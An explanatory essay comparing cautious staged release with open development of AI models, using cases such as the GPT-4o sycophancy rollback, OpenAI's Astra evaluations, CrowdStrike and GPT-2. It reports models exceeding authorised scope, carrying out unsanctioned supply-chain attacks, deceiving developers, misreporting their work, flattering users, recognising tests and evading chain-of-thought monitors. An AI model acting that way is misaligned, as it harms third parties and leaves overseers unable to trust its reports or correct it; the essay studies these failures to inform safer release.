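# Whether cautious release and open development make new AI systems safer

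## The two arguments and the terms they use

A company or research institute that has trained a new AI model must decide who may use it, how soon, and how much of it to publish. The models discussed here are mostly large general-purpose ones, which write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. People who worry about serious failures of such systems tend to advise developers either to release slowly and in steps, stopping if a step goes badly, or to develop in the open, so that outsiders can examine the system and find what its makers missed.

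Cautious release and open development both come from ordinary software, where companies try out early versions on a few users and volunteers read each other's code. In AI, the two conflict on one question, whether to publish a model's weights, and much of the vocabulary describes that choice.

### Weights, and who holds them

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, when the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly using huge amounts of text or other data. A large model has billions of them, and they determine what output it produces for a given input. Training the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that some 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's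 help or knowledge. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can make a model better at legal drafting or at a minority language, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the model's weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as the recent Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper. A company controls your dealings with a closed helper, while you can take an open-weight one home.

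Journalists and executives often call open-weight models "open source", which is too generous. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024), explains why AI needed a definition of its own. Anyone who has the source code of an ordinary program can reliably rebuild the running program from it. A language model gets its behaviour from a training process that even its creators find hard to repeat, so publishing the finished numbers is a long way from publishing the recipe. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission, and the Open Source Initiative requires developers to publish what makes those freedoms usable:

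- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the model;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the third item, a developer that cannot share some of the data may instead describe it fully, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice inside organisations, lists Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the well-known "open" models that do not meet this requirement, and gives OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a model that is actually open.

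### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of releases and sorted the ways of releasing a model into six levels: fully closed (nobody outside the developer has access), gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable, and fully open (anybody can rebuild the model). As access widens, outsiders can do more research and auditing, but the risks become harder for the developer to control.

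The second level, staged release, differs slightly from the others because it describes when a developer gives access more than how much access it gives. The developer widens access in steps, using what each step showed to decide on the next, and could pass through several of the other levels on the way. Solaiman's example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months of 2019. In her account, the time between stages is for watching what malicious users do and researching possible harms.

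Developers can also limit use of a model, at almost any level, to approved people or organisations. This is called restricted access, and it can cover the whole model or only its riskier abilities. It works fairly well when the model stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can revoke an account, but badly for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on.

Olmo 3 is a useful example of what each level adds. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it on 20 November 2025, and the announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), links to a demonstration page, a programming interface, the weights, the code and a technical report. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

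If Ai2 had kept Olmo 3 fully closed, outsiders would have seen only the examples Ai2 chose to show them. Hosted access lets anyone type a question and read the answer, which for Olmo 3 happens on a web page called the Playground. Users may come across a bad answer this way, but it is hard to do a systematic study. The next level is a programming interface, or API, through which an outsider's own software sends requests to the model. A researcher can use it to run thousands of test questions and count the failures, and a company can build a product on it. At both levels, whoever runs the service can still log and filter requests, limit their number, and close accounts.

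An outsider who downloads Olmo 3 and has suitable hardware can run it, inspect the numbers inside it, and fine-tune it for any purpose without Ai2 seeing any of this. Solaiman notes that a downloader can also weaken or switch off safety controls such as content filters.

Olmo 3 goes one level further. Ai2 (2025) published the whole training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also released the training code, the training logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training (Interconnects, *Olmo 3*). InfoQ (2025) explains that outsiders can therefore start from an earlier checkpoint, add different data or try another training method, and compare the results. The programmer Simon Willison highlights OlmoTrace, a tool that traces the model's answers back to its training data. Someone with only the weights can establish that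 the model gives a false answer, but they need the data to look for where it came from.

Few developers release models together with their training data, code and checkpoints. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM did so in September 2026 for six models, the largest with 375 billion weights, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

### Three kinds of failure

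"Safer" can mean several things. Bengio and colleagues separate the risks of malicious use from those of malfunction, and within malfunction they separate unreliable output from loss of control. That gives three kinds of failure. (They also discuss systemic risks, such as effects on employment, which come from how society takes up AI and can arise even if every system works as its makers intended.)

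The most familiar problem is an unintended fault that harms ordinary users, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dosage or a coding assistant writing a program with a security hole. The people harmed have good reason to complain, so wide use tends to produce reports of these faults.

In deliberate misuse, the model may do exactly what the user asked, and the user won't report the problem to the developer. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned their accounts. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards: trained refusals, filters on requests, monitoring, and closing accounts. Most of these work only when the model runs on a machine controlled by the developer or someone it trusts.

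The third kind is a system acting outside its instructions. That same year, OpenAI's agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models. This kind of failure can happen without a malicious user or a public release, since developers run their models in training, testing and research before releasing them. This is called internal use, and some models are never released.

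These distinctions matter for both arguments because a premise can be true of one kind of failure and false of another. For example, a developer might find many invented dosages during a month of trials with friendly customers but learn almost nothing about what a determined attacker could do.

### The argument for caution

Written out as premises, the case for slow, stepwise release runs as follows.

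- (A1) Time before release reveals serious faults.
- (A2) Small first steps limit the harm from the faults that remain.
- (A3) Defenders use the interval.
- (A4) The interval saves more than it costs.
- (A5) The danger comes through release, and rivals do not fill the gap.

Therefore developers who release new systems slowly and in steps prevent serious failures, or make them smaller.

The first three premises are separate reasons to wait, and each depends on different people. A1 depends on the developer and its testers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on something close to this premise when he asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. A2 covers faults that testing misses. If only a thousand people have the model, no more than that can run into the fault or exploit it, and the developer can repair it before the next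 million people get access.

Premise A3 is about third parties. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security holes in other people's software. The firms that maintain that software would like to use the model to fix the holes before criminals have anything similar. Their head start is the time during which defenders have a new ability and attackers do not. Delaying release to everyone gives these firms a warning at most, so A3 is usually paired with restricted access.

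Any one of these reasons would give waiting some value. Whether that value is enough to justify waiting depends on the other two premises. Waiting also has drawbacks, since people go without a useful tool and some harms it would have prevented still happen. A4 is the claim that the benefits of waiting are greater than these drawbacks. Whether this is true may depend on the model and the length of the delay.

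A5 has two parts. The first is that harm begins when a developer releases a model to users. If a system can do serious damage during internal use, delaying its release does not remove that danger and may prolong it. The second is that nobody else supplies the same ability during the delay. The relevant measure is the capability lag, the time between the best closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. If the lag is four months, a developer who holds a model back for a year keeps the ability out of circulation for at most four months. A rival could release a closed model with the same ability even sooner.

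### The argument for openness

The case for open development is shorter.

- (B1) More independent examiners find more faults.
- (B2) This carries over from program code to models, and what examiners find gets fixed.
- (B3) Openness helps defenders more than attackers.

Therefore systems that developers build in the open are safer than systems they build behind closed doors.

All three appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that many other companies signed. Earlier, more cautious versions exist too. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says one possible benefit of open models is that more people can help find and fix their flaws. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists outside oversight as one advantage of openness, but argues against openness for the most capable models.

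Unlike the reasons for caution, these premises are all needed for the argument to work. Having many examiners doesn't help if they can't understand what they examine, or if nobody repairs the flaws they find. The argument depends most on B2, the claim that outside scrutiny works for models despite their differences from source code. A programmer can read source code line by line, because another programmer wrote it, and can often correct a mistake by changing a few lines. The corresponding part of a model is a file of billions of numbers. Correcting a mistake there usually means more training, and then everyone who downloaded the old file has to replace it.

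B3 is the premise that security researchers gain more from the published files than attackers do. The argument needs it because attackers can study the same files and use the model itself. Amodei disputes this premise and thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more.

What "openness" includes also matters. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, examiners would have the code and detailed information about the data. The industry letter is about weights. Solaiman points to other materials, such as documentation and the developer's own test results, that help outsiders analyse a model's risks. A company could publish these without giving away the model.

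### Where the two arguments conflict

If a developer opens a closed model to a thousand approved users and discovers after a week that some have found a way round its refusals, it can add a filter, close the accounts, retrain the model and swap in the new version overnight, or shut down the service. If it had published the weights instead, it could still train a better version, but it could not make anyone use it. Hosting sites could take down the old file. Bengio and colleagues regard such removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person could find a copy that somebody had stored or posted elsewhere. Seger and colleagues add that people who exploit a flaw have an incentive to refuse the fix.

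There is hardly any dispute that the original developer loses control of a model's weights once they are released. The signatories of the industry letter accept this, and Amodei makes the same point from the other side. This loss of control conflicts with the argument for caution, which depends on being able to stop. Each step is supposed to inform the decision about the next, but once the weights are public, there are no more decisions to make about access. The release also can't be the small step recommended in A2, because the first thousand people to download the file can pass it to everyone else, and any remaining head start ends the same day.

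Keeping the weights private limits the outside research that the argument for openness relies on. Researchers see only as much of the model as the developer allows, on terms it can change, so their findings depend on its cooperation.

The two arguments do not conflict over every model. Cautious release has little benefit when a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Stronger models are often judged by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, releasing another may add little risk.

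Seger and colleagues argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially", but may become safe to open later, as safety methods improve and society grows more resilient. A developer who accepts this could combine caution with openness by testing a model in private, then offering it through a service for a while, and publishing the weights last.

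## What more testing before release can find

Premise A1 is that time before release reveals serious faults. This is hard to dispute for common faults. If a model goes wrong in one conversation out of a hundred, a few thousand test conversations will almost certainly show it. Rare faults need far more testing. Testers miss some faults however much they test, because they are measuring something else or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

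### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. The chance that 100,000 test conversations all go well is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90.5%, so the developer has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million conversations, because 0.999999^3,000,000 is about 5%.

After release, users quickly have enough conversations to expose rare faults. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. If each of them had just one conversation a week, a fault that causes a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations would turn up about 500 times in the first week.

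By the same arithmetic, a developer that has seen no failure in n test conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). That is plenty for comparing two models on something that happens once in a thousand tasks. But a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared could still happen as often as once in 18,000 tasks, and a one-in-a-million fault had only about a 5% chance of appearing.

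All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but attackers' conversations may not, because attackers look for faults deliberately. A criminal may start with a trick that ordinary users would not stumble on in a million conversations, so developers also test with their own human and automated attackers. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. OpenAI also tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. The model resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. This is a large improvement, but 330 tries is not many for an attacker who can automate them.

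### A bound on the faults that remain

Testers also repair what they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out a limit on how high it can still be. They were writing about ordinary software in the 1990s. Suppose a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at random at its own average rate r per hour, and suppose programmers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure. The derivation is short:

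1. A fault with rate r has a probability of e^(−r·t) of causing no failure during t hours of testing. In that case nobody repairs it.
2. A fault that survives goes on causing r failures per hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is therefore r·e^(−r·t), and the program's expected failure rate is the sum of these terms over all N faults.
3. The contribution is small when r is large, because testing has almost certainly caught the fault, and small when r is tiny, because the fault hardly ever strikes. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to r, which is (1 − r·t)·e^(−r·t), to zero. This gives r = 1/t.
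4. Putting r = 1/t back into r·e^(−r·t) gives 1/(e·t). No single fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate.
5. With N faults, the expected failure rate after testing is at most N/(e·t).

For example, 1,000 hours of testing is practically certain to find a fault that appears every 10 hours on average. It will almost certainly miss one that appears every 100,000 hours, but users will rarely encounter that fault. A fault that appears about every 1,000 hours is the worst, because testing has a 37% chance of missing it and users will encounter it more often. Allowing for the chance that testing finds each fault, it is expected to cause about 37 times as many failures after release as the 100,000-hour fault.

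Since t is in the denominator of the bound, N/(e·t), doubling the testing time halves the bound. A program with 100 initial faults and 1,000 hours of testing should fail, on average, no more than once every 27 hours. Getting to once every 54 hours takes another 1,000 hours of testing, and getting to once every 109 hours takes another 2,000. Each halving takes as many hours as all the testing before it. After ten months of testing, an eleventh month lowers the bound by only 9%. Neither the bound nor the expected failure rate reaches zero in any finite time, because every fault keeps some chance of slipping through.

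The bound is pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all N faults happen to have the rate 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude in rate, the bound is about four times too high. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the bound implies, and a botched repair caused the one that fell far short. In records from a telephone exchange, reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but it dropped after long use, apparently because operators had installed the equipment at new sites with different patterns of use.

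Numbers for a language model shouldn't be put into this formula. It assumes that repairing one fault leaves the others alone, but retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others. It also assumes that patterns of use stay the same, but they change as people find new things to do with the model. And it assumes that somebody notices every failure and repairs it correctly at once. It isn't clear how to count the faults in a file of billions of numbers, and each new version is partly a new object, so testing the old one provides less evidence about it. Diminishing returns from testing probably do still apply, at least for faults that cause failures at random.

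Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults that are hard to diagnose. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone identifies and repairs it, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). If d is 10, testers need ten times as long to reach the same bound. If nobody ever recognises the behaviour as a fault, d has no upper limit and more hours of the same testing don't help.

### The GPT-4o update

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The longer of the company's two accounts, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), goes through what the checks before release had shown:

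- The offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In the user trial, a small number of people got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like it.
- The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
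- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the unease of a few experts. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it reduced the damage by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the rollout began.

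The fault must have been common in the trial, because two days of mass use were enough to make it obvious. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks this reward, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model therefore did well in a trial that partly measured what it had been trained to do, which was to please people in the short term. Running the trial for another month would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

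The case does give A1 some support, because the expert testers noticed something before release. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, let problems such as deception or bad personality block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers who want to give feedback. But it also said that real use helps to reveal subtle faults, and that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. New uses like this are hard to test for before release.

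### Two Astra models

Seventeen months later, OpenAI's tests did stop a release. On 28 September 2026 the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what the user had authorised and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

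The fault seems to have come with an improvement. Earlier models sometimes gave up before finishing a task, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this less. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could also press on without asking permission, and in some cases use outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. A customer who tried it briefly might well have preferred it, as the trial users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o. This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour and based its decision on them. This is the best evidence here for A1.

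GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release at the start of that month, is a more awkward case. OpenAI's own tests changed how it released the model. Because Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and build attacks on them, OpenAI gave it the highest rating for cyber capability and required safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI also tested whether Astra, when given a difficult or impossible task, would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

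The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, also tested Astra before release and got a very different result. It put the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The exercises did not permit such attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it continued after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and in some it reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway.

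UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so 29.2% is not the rate a customer would see. It is still evidence of the model's own tendencies, and OpenAI's 0% was misleading about those if anyone took it as a general result. At a rate of 29.2%, ten runs of the right exercise have a 97% chance of showing the fault at least once, so finding it depended on thinking of the exercise.

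One explanation for the gap, put forward in the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, is that OpenAI had fixed the particular failure it tested for. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, the most serious kind of misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol, while the two milder kinds were almost equally common in both. The post also cites an earlier UK AISI result, in which Astra took actions such as supply-chain attacks up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. It concludes that OpenAI was patching symptoms and that the figures are hard to explain otherwise. This seems too strong, since training aimed at the worst behaviour could legitimately reduce it and leave minor faults alone. But a developer that trains against a known failure and then tests for something similar will tend to get a score that makes the model look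 safer than it is. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain which evaluations it had built after training and how the one based on an earlier security incident related to training. OpenAI added that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognise tests

Another objection to A1 is that a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can read it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models often wrote in their chain of thought that they might be being tested, and that they acted covertly less often when they wrote this.

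A model's ability to recognise tests can hide faults more effectively than rarity does. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those nine. A fault that occurs in one real conversation out of a million then occurs in one test out of ten million, so the developer needs about 30 million test conversations, instead of 3 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, no number of tests is enough. The developer also can't tell from a clean record whether the model recognises none, most or all of the tests.

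The problem may be getting worse. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Thezvi expects later Astra models always to recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison between two versions is weak evidence for that prediction, but the increase is bad for anyone who relies on tests.

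Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if it contains the model's real reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, so they are stronger evidence that Astra can do this than that it usually does. Still, the chain of thought is now a less reliable way for a developer to check whether a model is gaming its tests.

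Recognising a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra believed that the developers it deceived were imaginary, it may have seen no harm in deceiving them, and it sometimes said it was going ahead with an action because the action was harmless. UK AISI accepts that awareness of the simulation could have affected the results, but says the model still failed to follow its instructions. Such behaviour may not be confined to simulations. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute, quoted by Willison, is unsure how far the model realised that they were real.

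Defenders of pre-release testing reply that developers can make tests more realistic and let outsiders run some of them. OpenAI used 54,000 real coding tasks to make its tests more realistic, since a real task gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented one does. OpenAI also tested whether users could talk Astra out of its refusals, using a fixed set of hostile prompts. Half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so that Astra could not have learned that attacker's tricks. Outside testers bring scenarios that the developer didn't think of or didn't train against, as the gap between 0% and 29.2% shows.

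Testers can also measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company, where each worked as a research assistant and had chances to sabotage safety research. They examined separately whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment and how inclined they were to do so. Knowing this gives testers some idea of how far to trust a good result. Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so even a government institute depends on what the developer will share.

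These methods make tests more like real use, but some differences remain. Replaying real tasks covers only what people have already done with a model. UK AISI describes tests for this kind of misbehaviour as still at an early stage, because finding out whether a model will misbehave given the chance is much harder than finding out what it can do.

### Time spent testing and mere delay

In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, t is the number of hours of use or testing. If a model sits on a server for six months and nobody runs it, its faults stay the same and its developer learns nothing more about them. So A1 is a premise about work done before release, and a long wait is only indirect evidence of that work.

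Running more of an existing automated test may take very little calendar time, since a developer with enough computers can hold many test conversations at once. It takes longer to invent missing tests, read transcripts that automated graders can't judge, give outsiders access and wait for their results, and retrain the model to fix any problems. For GPT-4o, a short delay to build a test for sycophancy would have been more useful than a long one spent collecting more thumbs-up ratings.

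After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the decision. Testing led OpenAI to adjust this model's refusals too, because it had become easier in some respects to talk out of them. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests for misbehaviour, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. This fault is similar to one of the two for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

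## Releasing in stages

Testing misses some faults, which users then encounter. Premise A2 is that starting with a small release limits the harm these faults do. Software companies have released software in stages for years. Hilton (2017) reports in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that new releases have caused so many outages at Google that its engineers now assume every new release may contain a bug.

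### How a partial rollout works

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method. Engineers send a small share of a service's traffic to the new version, called the canary after the birds miners used to detect gas. The rest still goes to the old version, the control. Because both run at the same time, a problem that appears only in the canary is probably due to the new version. Comparing figures from before and after a release is less reliable, since people use a service differently on a Sunday than on a Monday.

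The engineers choose a few measures in advance, perhaps a dozen at most, that closely track what users experience. For a website, the best measures are usually the share of requests that fail and the response time. The engineers also have to look at the canary's figures separately. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. Only 1% of requests fail across the whole service, which could pass for ordinary noise, but the canary's figures make the fault obvious.

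If the canary does clearly worse than the control, the engineers pause the rollout and go back to the old version. If the two look alike, they give the new version a larger share of traffic. The first step can catch crashes and failed requests, and later steps have enough traffic to reveal subtler problems. Each step has to be large and long enough to resemble normal use. A fault that appears only under heavy load won't show up when traffic is low, and if a job such as encoding a video takes hours, the step must last at least that long.

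The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). This is only a rough guide, because Waze is estimating its own success in an article that promotes the tool it uses.

### One fault in 100,000 sessions

If a chatbot has 10 million sessions a day and a new version harms the user in one session out of 100,000, a full release would harm about 100 people on the first day. If the developer starts with 1% of sessions, the new version would handle 100,000 of them that day and harm about one person.

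The small step is also less likely to reveal the fault. The chance that all 100,000 sessions go well is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%, so a developer who moves to full release if the first day goes well will miss the fault more than a third of the time. Staying at 1% for three days raises the chance that the fault occurs from 63% to 95%, and harms about three people.

The developer also has to notice the fault and reverse the release. Suppose it recognises the problem after five complaints, then needs a day to diagnose it and switch back. With a full release, five people are harmed in little more than an hour and about 100 more during that day, for a total of about 105. With a 1% release, it takes about five days to reach five complaints, and one more person is harmed during the day of diagnosis, for a total of about six.

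The first five people are harmed with or without staging. Staging reduces the number harmed while the developer is reacting, so a developer who could switch back within ten minutes would gain very little from it. Staging helps much more when complaints are slow. If each person complains a week after being harmed, a full release harms about 800 people before the developer switches back, compared with about 13 at the 1% step.

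This arithmetic treats harms as separate and roughly equal. Google points out that its version leaves out incidents such as data leaks, where a single failure can do great damage even in the smallest step.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update, which it withdrew 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed "millions of Windows devices", according to The Hacker News (2024).

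CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this happened. The update was a file of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. Each rule had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this caused no problems, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field and the program never checked it. On 19 July, one of the two new rules required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to check it, it read past the end of the list of values, and Windows crashed.

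CrowdStrike had tested this kind of rule, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The software that checked new rules was built on the mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 values. Four earlier rules had also worked normally on customers' machines in March and April. This added to the company's confidence, though none of those rules had used the faulty field.

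The company already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule files skipped these steps because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks. Any Windows machine that had a recent version of Falcon and was online during the 78 minutes could get the new file.

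The crash is a very strong case for A2. It came the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine notification, so releasing the update to a thousand machines first would very probably have revealed the problem while all the others kept working. CrowdStrike now tries new rules on a canary group and then on successively larger groups. After each step it waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance, and it can reverse the update if something looks wrong. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra steps as completed. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. The drawback is that the last machines to get a new rule go without its protection for longer.

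Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but people still had to restore the ones that had crashed. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level, which is within the normal weekly variation.

### The staged release of GPT-2

AI has an early example of staging, though it worked differently. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs, but said it would not publish the model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld it because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce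 the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did and give the field more time to discuss the matter.

At first OpenAI published only a small version. It adopted the plan of a "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review describes as a revision of its original stance. The four versions came out as follows:

- February 2019: 124 million weights (OpenAI first gave the number as 117 million);
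- May 2019: 355 million (first given as 345 million), with samples of text from all four sizes to help researchers learn to detect it;
- August 2019: 774 million;
- November 2019: the full 1.5 billion.

In a canary release, a few people get the finished product first. OpenAI instead released GPT-2 to everyone in increasingly capable versions, and it could not take a version back once it was out. Harm from the early versions was limited because they were weak, and OpenAI had to judge from them what the stronger ones would do. It also gave larger versions to research partners before publishing them.

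Some of their findings informed the next step. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said it was more inclined to publish because the last increase was small. Other findings were less reassuring. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had thought that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

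OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not be aware of all threats. People ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them, so a careful spammer could easily have gone unnoticed.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and at least one group published its copy of the full model before OpenAI did. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling reproduced GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give other developers a complete test case.

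The decision to withhold GPT-2 had critics from the start. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang argued that restricting access may be the only protection against a destructive technology such as a lethal virus, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. His example was Photoshop, which he said did little damage because everyone learned that photographs can be faked. He thought withholding GPT-2 would slow research and public awareness for no real gain, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

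The outcome doesn't settle this dispute, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. Zhang could say that the lack of known misuse shows the danger was small, and OpenAI could say that the slow release helped keep it small. The case does show that a developer can learn useful things between stages, and that rivals may not wait while it does.

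### What has to be true for staging to work

Small first steps reduce harm when four conditions hold:

- the harm appears early, before the developer takes the next step;
- it appears even among a small number of users;
- someone is looking for it;
- the developer can withdraw access.

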